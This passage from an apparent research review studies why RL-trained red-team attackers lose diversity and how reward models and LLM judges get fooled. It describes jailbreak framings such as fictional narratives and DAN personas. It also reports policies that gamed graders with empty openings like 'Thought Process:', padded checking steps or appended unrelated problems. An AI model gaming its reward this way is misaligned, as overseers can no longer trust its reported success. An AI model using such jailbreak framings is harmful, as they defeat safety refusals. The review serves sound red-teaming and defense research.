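They then divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group, which cancels the advantage of being common. With this change the agent kept using both endpoints. The researchers also trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and measured what share of the valid answers each model could find:

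| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | Rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean and DNA interactions | 10% | 61% |

Both versions had the same sampling budget and a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The comparison strongly suggests that frequency matters, but it doesn't completely isolate the training dynamics, because dividing by frequency also changes the end point of training. At the new end point, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the change works partly as a bonus for rare answers.

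### Entropy collapse and sharpening

Researchers have found a related loss of randomness when training reasoning models. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and coding, by default without a KL penalty. They tracked policy entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came within the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. After that, entropy kept falling toward zero and performance barely improved.

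They explain the drop with a formula for softmax policies. In continuous time it is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\ln p_i,\; \frac{dz_i}{dt}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy and the covariance weights each output by its probability. Entropy falls when the outputs that training reinforces are already the likely ones. It rises when training reinforces a rare output. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the loss to tokens with positive advantages, which fits this account. It also reports that the link between entropy and performance varies a lot from task to task, so the neat curve that Cui and colleagues fitted between the two may not hold in general.

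An attacker may begin in the opposite situation, since its most likely output is a failure. In the worked example, the policy's total entropy rises from 0.154 to about 0.90 (in natural-log units) by the time success reaches 50%, then falls to 0.152 at 99%. Over the same period, the normalized entropy of the two exploits alone falls from 0.92 to 0.14. Comparing only the policy's total entropy at the start and end would miss this loss. In two of Tava's three runs, the spread of attacks also rose during the first updates before it fell, which fits this pattern but could have other explanations.

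Token entropy can also be misleading because an attacker that always writes thriller plots may still have high entropy over the hero's name.

A related idea is sharpening, in which reinforcement learning concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favored. Lochab and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect. Accuracy on the first try went up, but the chance of at least one correct answer in many tries sometimes went down. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* attributes this drop to models repeating the same guess on a problem, which makes extra tries useless.

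That warning sign may never appear in red teaming, because one fictional frame can work for hundreds of harmful requests, whereas a math answer solves only one problem. The success rate over many tries can therefore stay high even after the attacker has lost all its other exploits.

### The generator's best response

Sinha and colleagues note that researchers first observed mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that a sample came from real data. The generator learns to raise that estimate. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator's objective is again a weighted average of scores, so it does best by always producing the sample with the highest score. If several samples tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good.

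Variety has to come from changes in the discriminator. Suppose the real data contain equal numbers of X and Y, and the generator produces only X. With $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ as the frequencies of a sample in the two sources, the best discriminator gives it the score

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

X then scores 0.5/1.5, or one third, because the generator makes too much of it, and Y scores 1. The generator's best response is to switch entirely to Y, after which X scores 1. The two networks can repeat this cycle without the generator ever producing both. Both score one half only when the generator makes X and Y equally often, and then it no longer gains by switching.

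An attacker trained against a frozen target and grader is like a GAN's generator trained against a fixed discriminator, in that its favorite exploit doesn't lose value through overuse. Training the target too could make an overused exploit less rewarding, but the attacker may then move to the next one, as the generator circles between X and Y. Red teaming also has no collection of real attacks whose proportions the attacker must match, whereas a GAN's data determine how common X and Y should be.

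### Five causes and their predictions

These mechanisms can operate together, but they make different predictions.

| Cause | Which exploit should take over | What should change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The one with the highest average reward, in every run | Making the rewards equal |
| Dynamics | One with an early lead, even if all are tied | Removing the effect of frequency on the updates |
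| Exploration | One that the attacker happened to sample, while others never came up | Larger samples, or examples of the missing exploits |
| Starting model | The one that the untrained attacker used most | A different starting model |
| Fixed target | Any exploit, for as long as it keeps working | Training the target to resist it |

Repeated runs can separate some of these causes. If the objective is the main cause, attackers with different seeds and starting models should converge on the same exploit. If the starting model is the main cause, the exploit should change with the model but not with the seed. A difference in reward alone doesn't explain Casper and colleagues' two templates very well, unless one of the attackers was still moving toward the better exploit. The templates are consistent with an early lead that grew, or with a failure to sample the alternative.

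Adding missing exploits to the attacker's training data would help to separate exploration from dynamics. Exploits that earn as much reward as the others should persist if the attacker had only failed to find them, but fade again if the dynamics are responsible. The Gopher attacker had trained on many kinds of successful question before reinforcement learning began, and most of them still became rare, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation there. But those questions may have earned less reward than the ones about invisibility, so the objective could be a cause.

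If the attacker settles on one attack mainly because its target is fixed, it should switch to another once the defender learns to refuse that attack, since the attack's reward should fall. A fixed target can't be the main cause if the attacker keeps narrowing its range of attacks while the defender improves.

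## Does an attacker stay varied when the defender is trained against it?

Co-training turns the target into a defender, which trains on the attacker's prompts and earns reward for resisting them. This is meant to stop the exploit the attacker uses most from working, so that the attacker has to look for others. *ACEA* (2026), which introduces an arena for testing attackers against defenders, lists five systems that train the two sides together for safety.

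The earlier example with two exploits shows when this could work. At a success rate of 99%, the attacker used exploit A 97.1% of the time and exploit B 1.9%. Suppose the defender learns to resist A, so that A works only one time in ten while B still always works. The attacker's average reward $J$ drops to about 0.12. A's reward is now slightly below that average and B's is far above it, so A's logit falls at a rate of about 0.016, B's rises at about 0.017, and the gap between them starts to narrow.

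Suppose instead that the defender becomes equally resistant to both exploits, so that each works half the time. Both still earn slightly more than the average, because the attacker's harmless outputs earn nothing. A's logit then rises about 50 times as fast as B's, and the attacker keeps narrowing toward A. Training the defender therefore helps keep the attacker varied only if it weakens the favorite exploit more than the alternatives. Even then, the attacker may just alternate between exploits, as a GAN's generator can.

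### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence that co-training preserves variety. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each game has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt, which is either a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. It rewrites the prompt to make its intent harder to recognize.
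2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies.
3. A classifier judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. On these points the attacker's reward is the exact opposite.

The harmless seeds prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. The attacker also earns reward when its rewrite stays in the seed's category, harmful or harmless. Each role reasons in a hidden passage before writing its prompt or reply. Every training step updates the shared weights from both roles' results, using REINFORCE++, a simpler algorithm related to PPO.

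For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender. The self-play attacker's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by embedding similarity. GPT-4o then sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 published tactics. With the frozen defender, 86.3% of the attacks wrapped the request in a detailed narrative. With self-play, the most common tactic was playing down the request, at 29.8%, followed by narratives at 27.6% and implied harm at 24.4%. The variety of tactics was equivalent to 4.6 equally common tactics with self-play and 1.9 with the frozen defender.

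The gap in tactics is large, and it was smaller but still present when the researchers looked only at harmless seeds. But training the defender alongside the attacker can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the hidden reasoning from self-play, the attacker became the least diverse of all, even less diverse than the one trained against a frozen defender. The paper credits the diversity to co-evolution "rather than any particular training ingredient", but its own ablation suggests that, at least in this setup, co-training kept the attacks varied only in combination with hidden reasoning.

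The 17.8% is also measured against an attacker that had narrowed. The self-play attacker was only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model. If both percentages describe the same runs, the attacker with the frozen defender finished about 12% less diverse than the untrained model, so self-play mostly prevented a loss of variety.

### Varied attacks that rarely work

The self-play attacker succeeded less often as the defender improved, and by the end of training nearly all of the defender's replies to its attacks were harmless. The tactic labels cover a sample of everything the attacker wrote, whether or not it worked, so they don't show how many working exploits it still had.

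When nearly every attack fails, the rewards contain little information about which tactic is better, and the attacker may stay varied only because no tactic is rewarded much more than the others. Advocates of co-training partly hope for this, since an exploit that has stopped working should lose its advantage. But staying varied for this reason is different from continuing to find new exploits that work.

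Liu and colleagues also offer evidence that the attacks are new. They measured perplexity, which is higher for text to which a model assigns lower probability. The untrained model's perplexity was 8.6 on its own attacks and between 20.0 and 24.7 on the self-play attacks. This shows that training changed what the attacker writes, but an attacker that repeated one improbable prompt could score just as high.

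The paper also gives a theoretical argument for co-training. It proves that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. If one prompt still worked, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium. The attacker's best response in this proof is therefore to collapse completely onto that one prompt. The guarantee depends on an attacker that could find any remaining weakness, and does not cover a defender that has only learned to resist the attacks its opponent happens to write.

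### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that sharing weights between the attacker and defender mixes up their objectives and can make attacks less diverse or lead the attacker to refuse its task. Self-RedTeam offers some support for the concern about refusals. When Liu and colleagues built it on Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks, although with Qwen models it almost never refused.

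In AdvGame, the attacker and defender are separate models. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt, and the defender gives two replies to each. A judge model picks the better reply to each version, then the more successful of the two attacks. Both models learn from these choices through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The attacker wins by getting the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If its reward were the opposite of the defender's, it could also win by making the defender produce gibberish.

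Paulus and colleagues tested whether training the attacker improves the defender. When they trained the attacker only to produce the right output format, the resulting defender let through 16.6% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a benchmark built from tactics real users have tried. When they also trained the attacker to attack, the defender let through 8.5%. The researchers suggest that training the attacker makes the attacks "more diverse and challenging". But the test measures only the defender, so the improvement could have come from an attacker that was stronger but no more varied.

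AdvGRPO, the system that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, also uses separate models but trains both with GRPO. The attacker first trains alone, and then the two models take turns, switching every ten steps for up to 500 steps. The defender earns reward for resisting attacks and for helpful answers to harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the attacker tends to narrow to a few framings. They stop training once the attacker's reward levels off, because continuing would risk overfitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

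They also tried two ways of keeping the attacker's word choices random. The first, an entropy bonus, rewards uncertainty in the first five tokens of an attack, where the framing usually appears. It applies only when average token entropy falls below a set level. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales each token's contribution to an update so that increases and decreases in entropy roughly cancel.

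| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Neither OPEFO nor the bonus restored variety in the attacker's strategies. OPEFO preserved the attacker's strength, but the thriller and crime-novel framings remained. The bonus produced the attacker described earlier, which varied its settings but always kept them harmless. The bonus also lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points, and a bonus 50% larger made the output incoherent.

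However, these figures aren't direct evidence about co-training, because all three attackers in the table trained against a frozen target, GPT-4.1. Their reward also depended partly on how well each prompt followed the attack strategy in the attacker's instructions, which may have discouraged other approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions but did not test this.

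### What got past the defenders

The defenders' test results are indirect evidence of how varied their attackers were. Paulus et al. and Bullwinkel et al. both trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender and tested it on the same four benchmarks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after co-training.

| Benchmark | AdvGame, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker |
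|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 8.1% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% → 1.2% | 23.7% → 2.0% | 23.7% → 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 31.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 39.3% → 24.0% |

The two studies used different judges, which probably explains much of the difference between their starting figures, so the relative improvements are safer to compare. AdvGRPO with the larger attacker cut successful HarmBench attacks by 75% but successful DAN attacks by only 39%. AdvGame cut successful attacks by 85% on HarmBench and 72% on DAN.

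DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a family of jailbreaks that users have shared online, many of which tell the model to adopt a persona with no restrictions. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their defender did poorly on them because its attacker used so few kinds of attack. The effect of attacker size fits this explanation. Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one cut successful WildJailbreak attacks by a third but barely changed the DAN result, as one might expect if the stronger attacker still wrote no attacks of this kind. But these are single runs, and the DAN result varied by several percentage points across three seeds in a shorter version of the training.

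Results from AdvGame make the explanation less certain. With Llama-3.1-8B as the defender, 42.0% of DAN attacks got through, down from 49.3%, even though the defender blocked most attacks from the other benchmarks. The weakness can therefore persist without GRPO. With Qwen as the defender and an attacker that had learned only the output format, 15.0% of DAN attacks got through, so a defender can improve a lot on DAN without facing a skilled attacker. The base model and the training recipe evidently matter too, and a high success rate for DAN attacks is by itself weak evidence that the attacker used in training was narrow.

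### Three runs in which the attacker kept narrowing

Tava measured the attacker directly during co-training, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, as the defender. Each of the 12 rounds had two attacker updates with GRPO and one defender update with DPO. The attacker was rewarded only for success. The defender learned to prefer a short refusal over the harmful reply it had given, and to prefer its ordinary answer over a refusal when the request was harmless.

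The main measure is Attack Diversity Retention (ADR). For each goal $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average embedding distance between the attacks that the attacker writes for that goal after $u$ updates. Then

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of that spread. Tava checked the attackers every four rounds:

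| ADR | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Round 12, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

After 24 attacker updates, the three attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their spread, and their first-try success against the untrained defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. All three runs met Tava's test for collapse at round 12, but none did at round 4 or round 8.

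Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, so stopping early would have suggested that training made the attacks more varied. In Run 1, ADR reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update.

The mix of successful strategies changed too. Hypothetical framing made up 14.4% of successes in the first three updates and 63.2% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a summary or a translation, fell from 53.2% to 15.7%. These figures pool the three runs, so the runs with the most successes count most. In Run 3, which ended with its successes spread over four families, hypothetical framing made up 38% of successes in the last three updates.

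### How much Tava's runs can show

The experiment shows that an attacker can narrow during co-training. It had no comparison group with a frozen defender, so it doesn't show whether co-training slowed the narrowing, sped it up or had no effect. An attacker facing a frozen defender might have lost far more than 39%.

Tava also decided to end the experiment after seeing low diversity in all three runs, which was not the original plan. Because diversity fluctuated, stopping at that point can exaggerate an effect. In Run 1, for instance, ADR rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. The final checks used new samples from the same attackers, so they guard against an unlucky sample but not against stopping at a low point. All three runs ended close together, which is somewhat reassuring, but they shared the same 26 test goals.

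Some of the loss of variety probably comes from attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28% and 32%. The confidence intervals all exclude zero loss, so some narrowing remains, but they also include losses smaller than the 25% threshold used in the main test. The adjustment is rough because nearly all the later attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest length group, which has no upper limit.

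There is some evidence that training made the defenders harder to attack. In the last three updates, a median of about 40% of attacks succeeded against the current defender. Against the untrained defender, on a different set of goals, the final attackers succeeded on the first try between 58% and 81% of the time. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

So these attackers seem to have narrowed while their defenders were improving, which counts against the theory that attackers collapse mainly because their targets never change. But success against the current defender had started at about 4%, so the defenders never caught up, and hypothetical framing kept earning reward. This may be the unhelpful case from the two-exploit example, where the defender improves but the favorite exploit is still at least as rewarding as the alternatives.

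### Can these results all be right?

The studies seem to disagree about whether co-training preserves variety, but they measured different things under different conditions. The main differences between Self-RedTeam and Tava's experiment are these:

| | Self-RedTeam | Tava's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Attacker trained against a frozen defender | Untrained attacker |
| Embedding distance | Between attacks on many different seeds | Between attacks on the same goal |
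| Attacker's algorithm | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
| Defender's training | At every step, using the shared weights | After every second attacker update, on at most 64 successful attacks |
| Attacker's success against the current defender | Fell | Rose |

The results conflict partly because they use different baselines. Self-RedTeam's 17.8% and Tava's 37% to 39% could both be correct if co-training substantially reduces the loss of variety but still leaves the attacker less varied than when it started. This doesn't explain the whole conflict, because Self-RedTeam's attacker was also slightly more varied than its untrained version.

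The way the studies measured distance could explain part of that gap. Attacks on different seeds are about different topics, and embeddings mostly encode topic. The average distance was 0.83 for the untrained model in Self-RedTeam and 0.22 to 0.24 in Tava's runs. The studies used different embedding models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but topic probably accounts for much of the larger figure. If so, an attacker could lose much of its variety within each topic without changing the overall average much. Topic can't explain the difference in tactics between Self-RedTeam's two attackers, because they rewrote the same seeds.

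GRPO is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Self-RedTeam's attacker narrowed severely against a frozen defender without GRPO, and the early red-team attackers narrowed under PPO and A2C. GRPO might still make the problem worse. Paulus and colleagues tried it in AdvGame and found that training became unstable and the defender weaker, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues got stable training when they normalized each reward separately and used an attacker that already had some skill. Neither comparison shows how GRPO affects the attacker's variety, because both concern stability and the defender's safety.

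The speed of the defender's updates seems the most promising explanation. Self-RedTeam's defender learned at every step and reduced the attacker's success, while Tava's defenders learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round, even though a single batch could contain several hundred successes. When the defender learns slowly, an exploit can become dominant before its reward falls. Active Attacks is an intermediate design that strengthens the target only periodically. But Self-RedTeam's two roles also shared weights, so training the defender may have kept the attacker from specializing, and the results without hidden reasoning show that frequent updates alone are not enough.

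### Variety in developers' own tests

Researchers at AI developers have published figures on variety, but some of the clearest come from controlled experiments. Tava works at Microsoft, as do Bullwinkel and colleagues. Tava's ADR figures describe attacks on a Microsoft model, but Tava says the experiment doesn't cover deployed systems.

Some designers of co-training systems add other sources of variety instead of relying on the defender. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds a diversity penalty to the attacker's reward, alongside scores for the attack's meaning and the defender's reply. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that trains against a collection of different defenders at once. The attacker earns reward for causing valid failures, such as a successful prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model working on another task. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack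 and completing their original task.

*GPT-Red* describes an initial attempt at self-play with only one defender, and reports that using several improves diversity. This makes sense if the defenders have different weaknesses and the attacker can tell which one it faces, because no single exploit would then be best against all of them. An attacker that couldn't tell them apart might settle on whatever worked against most. The improvement suggests that training against a single defender, even one that kept learning, had left the attacker less varied than it could have been.

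## What do models learn when a reward model or answer checker is the thing being fooled?

A red-team attacker can earn reward by making the target misbehave or by triggering a mistake in the grader. A model trained on math or science questions has no separate target, so every exploit it finds is a false positive, meaning a bad answer that the grader accepted. Some researchers train a policy to find such answers on purpose, but in most documented cases an ordinary policy drifted into an exploit while being trained to solve problems.

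### A model that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy drifted. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE with a KL penalty. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the smaller model's response and a reference answer, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

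The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.3% of cases the whole response was "Thought Process:", and in another 3% it was only a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct. The other phrases on the published list are similar openings. The entropy of the output was lower than that of an even split between two phrases.

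Other exploits would have worked about as well. Zhao and colleagues later tested ten fixed strings on the same judge, using five sets of questions. On average, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 79% of the time, the promise to work step by step 78% and "Solution" 82%. These weren't the training questions, so the rates during training may have differed. Still, the policy used one opening about 30 times as often as another that worked almost equally well, and "Solution" doesn't appear on the list of its outputs. An early lead or a higher starting probability explains this better than a difference in reward.

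Zhao and colleagues also show a run that didn't collapse, so this outcome wasn't inevitable.

### Why an exploit that ignores the question spreads so fast

Most correct answers fit only one question. An empty opening fits all of them, so the policy can practice it on every prompt.

A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose training covers $N$ questions and the policy's average success rate is $J$. A generic exploit has one logit shared by all questions, and the grader accepts it on a share $q$ of them. A specific exploit always works, but only on one question, and has its own logit. If the policy tries both with the same small probability $p$, the gradients are

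$$\text{generic: } p\,(q-J) \qquad\qquad \text{specific: } \frac{p\,(1-J)}{N}$$

With 1,000 questions and a success rate of 20%, the generic exploit grows faster once the grader accepts it on more than 20.08% of questions. In a real network, training on one question also changes behavior on others, so the contrast is less extreme. But Zhao and colleagues' policy went through its questions only once, with four samples for each, so a trick that suited a single question had four chances to earn reward, compared with about 120,000 for the generic opening.

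The first formula also suggests that a generic exploit gains probability only while the grader accepts it more often than the policy's usual output. A judge that accepts an empty opening 20% of the time is therefore a danger mainly to policies that rarely succeed, but if it accepts the opening 80% of the time, even a fairly good policy can drift toward using it.

An opening also takes little discovery. Ordinary solutions often begin with such a phrase, so the policy only has to learn to stop there.

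### Other questions, other judges

Zhao and colleagues tested ten strings on 12 judges, all from 2024 or 2025. The strings were openings, translations of "Solution", punctuation marks and a blank space. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted the strings.

| Judge | "Thought process:", grade-school math | "Thought process:", competition math | All strings and question sets, average | Highest single rate |
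|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.9% | 82.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 86.5% | 91.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 1.5% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 34.4% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 37.9% | 87.0% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The opening fooled the first two judges on nearly every kind of question. With the others, its success depended on the material. Harder problems made it less effective against GPT-4o but more effective against Claude 4 Sonnet. The most effective string also varied. Claude 4 Sonnet was fooled at its highest rate by a blank space, on a set of high-school problems. A policy trained against another judge might therefore have settled on a different exploit, but the researchers report a collapsed run with only one judge.

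Searching a large collection of sentences for close neighbors of the known strings turned up more of them. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step," on half of the grade-school problems. Such variants probably all exploit the same weakness, which is that the judge can approve a response with no answer in it.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer with the reference, which would make the response almost irrelevant. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate from 88% to zero on grade-school math and from 79% to 3% on the high-school set. The rate also fell from 51% to 5% on one set of general reasoning questions, but only from 62% to 50% on another, so this can't be the whole explanation. Having the judge reason first and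 vote over five attempts didn't reliably lower the acceptance rate, and with the 7-billion-parameter judge it raised the rate on grade-school problems from 13% to 88%.

### Scoring each step

Process reward models score every step of a solution, and a formula combines the scores into a reward. Ordinary policies have found exploits that depend closely on this formula, even though scoring every step should make it harder for empty answers to earn a high reward.

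In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy with GRPO on competition problems, using two process reward models. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a model that writes a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. *Stop Summation* (2025) documents similar failures when step rewards are added up.

| How the reward was computed | What the policy converged on | Source |
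|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score | One stock sentence with no mathematics | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Score of the last step | Elaborate but wrong solutions | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Verdict on the whole response | An unrelated problem, solved correctly, after the real attempt | Rahman and colleagues |
| Verdict plus share of correct steps | Simple operations split into many steps | Rahman and colleagues |
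| Verdict plus step rewards divided by the number of steps | The whole solution in one step | Rahman and colleagues |
| Sum of step rewards | Steps of "thinking" that never solve anything | *Stop Summation* |

The first row shows the most complete collapse. The policy always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is very high. The policy earned the full reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero.

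The policy in the second row earned a reward above 0.8, but its accuracy never passed 4%. To find out what it had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on these problems and the trained one scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing, so 43% of the gain came from style. The paper calls the rest of the gain content, but because accuracy was so low, the rest may consist largely of deeper patterns that the grader also overrates.

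Tests before training gave little warning of either exploit. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores of the graders tested, so style looked harmless. The researchers had also used gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Against the grader that uses the last step's score, the best string raised the average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Against the one that uses the lowest step score, the search failed, but reinforcement learning then found an exploit that earned full reward. The search had to keep the flawed solution, while the policy was free to omit it. Tiwari and colleagues didn't retrain either grader or check whether repeated runs would end in different exploits.

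In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to earn full reward by adding an unrelated problem within 50 to 100 training steps for two versions of the grader. A third version, which graded only the final answer, resisted this exploit until about step 400. Accuracy on the real problems dropped to nearly zero with all three versions. The curves don't show whether the policy kept adding the same problem or used many different ones.

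To counter the exploits, the researchers left the grader unchanged and added format rules that required one answer with nothing after it. With these rules and the best grader, the policy scored 47.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with an answer key. The three exploits arose under different reward formulas, so they don't show that a single grader had three equally exploitable weaknesses.

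*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one exploit following another in a model trained to write critiques that resemble human ones. When the reward counted only how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points, but after long training the model repeated identical critiques. They then instructed the grader to check for repetition first.

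Some graders directly reward agreement among a policy's answers. Rahman and colleagues also tried treating the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. Training went well at first, but after 150 steps the policy began giving identical wrong answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that such a reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The loss of variety is itself the exploit here, because any disagreement among the samples lowers the reward.

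### Counting exploits by search

Reinforcement learning runs show what a policy settled on, but seldom what else would have worked. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for alternatives without training a policy. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, made the final answer wrong and tried five kinds of edit at five sizes. An edit counted as an exploit if the wrong solution scored higher than the correct one.

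Most of the exploits added confident checking steps after the wrong answer. With an average over steps, this works by simple arithmetic. If a solution has $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with mean score $\bar u$ changes the average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r)$$

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises it by 0.15. Adding steps can't raise the score if it is the lowest step score instead. On one process reward model, the search found 44 exploits when the step scores were averaged and one when the minimum was used. But using the minimum also drove Tiwari and colleagues' policy to its stock sentence, so changing the formula can block one exploit and make another more rewarding.

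A search that kept only the highest-scoring edits found exploits in 12% of the 25 combinations of edit kind and size. With the same budget, a search designed to keep the best edit in every combination found exploits in 40%, and random edits found them in 48%. So keeping only the highest-scoring edits narrows the range of exploits found, even without reinforcement learning. However, 25 combinations is a small number, and edits of the same kind but different sizes count separately.

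Every exploit found on this grader also raised the score on a second process reward model, but by no more than 0.005, a small fraction of the gain on the first grader.

### A policy trained to attack

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained attackers deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, targets reward models that imitate human preferences, for which there is no answer key. A second reward model therefore stands in for the truth. With $R_1$ as the target's score and $R_2$ as the second model's, the attacker's reward is

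$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) \quad\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to prompt $x$. Responses below that threshold always earn less. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gained most from responses that the second model found terrible and the target still considered above average.

For comparison, they trained ordinary policies for three times as long as was useful. People then judged whether the response the target preferred was really the worse one.

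| Target | Attacker's success | Overtrained ordinary policy's success | Main flaw in the attacker's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | No punctuation |

In a related experiment with simulated preferences, the overtrained policy's responses were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. So a policy's drift can be a poor guide to its grader's worst flaws, at least over a few hundred steps.

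All three flaws are independent of the prompt, but they don't produce identical text. A response that repeats its prompt changes with each prompt, so a check for near-duplicates could miss the collapse.

Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly to other graders, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. The first and third attackers used the same second reward model, so that choice can't explain why they found different flaws. As in Casper and colleagues' experiments, the exploit seems to depend heavily on the grader. But Bukharin and colleagues illustrate one flaw per target and don't count others. Their method also can't reward a bad response that both reward models score highly.

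### What retraining the grader achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject empty openings. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it incorrect. They added these examples to 160,000 graded answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both. The new judge accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and at most 2.9%, although none of the strings was in the added data. Its agreement with human graders remained high.

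The added examples account for only part of the improvement. The same model accepted the strings 12.6% of the time before any fine-tuning, and 1.1% of the time, with a maximum of 11.5%, after fine-tuning on the original 160,000 answers alone. The researchers report no new reinforcement learning run against the hardened judge, so its resistance to ten known strings doesn't show what exploits a policy trained against it would find.

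Shihab and Afrin attacked again after retraining. On problems they had kept out of the repair, the share with an exploit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The worst remaining attack still gained about two thirds as much as before. Repairing with random attacks, or only with the strongest ones, worked at least as well as repairing with a varied collection. But all 20 exploits in the main repair set were padding of the same kind, so the experiment couldn't test whether varied attacks protect against a different kind of exploit.

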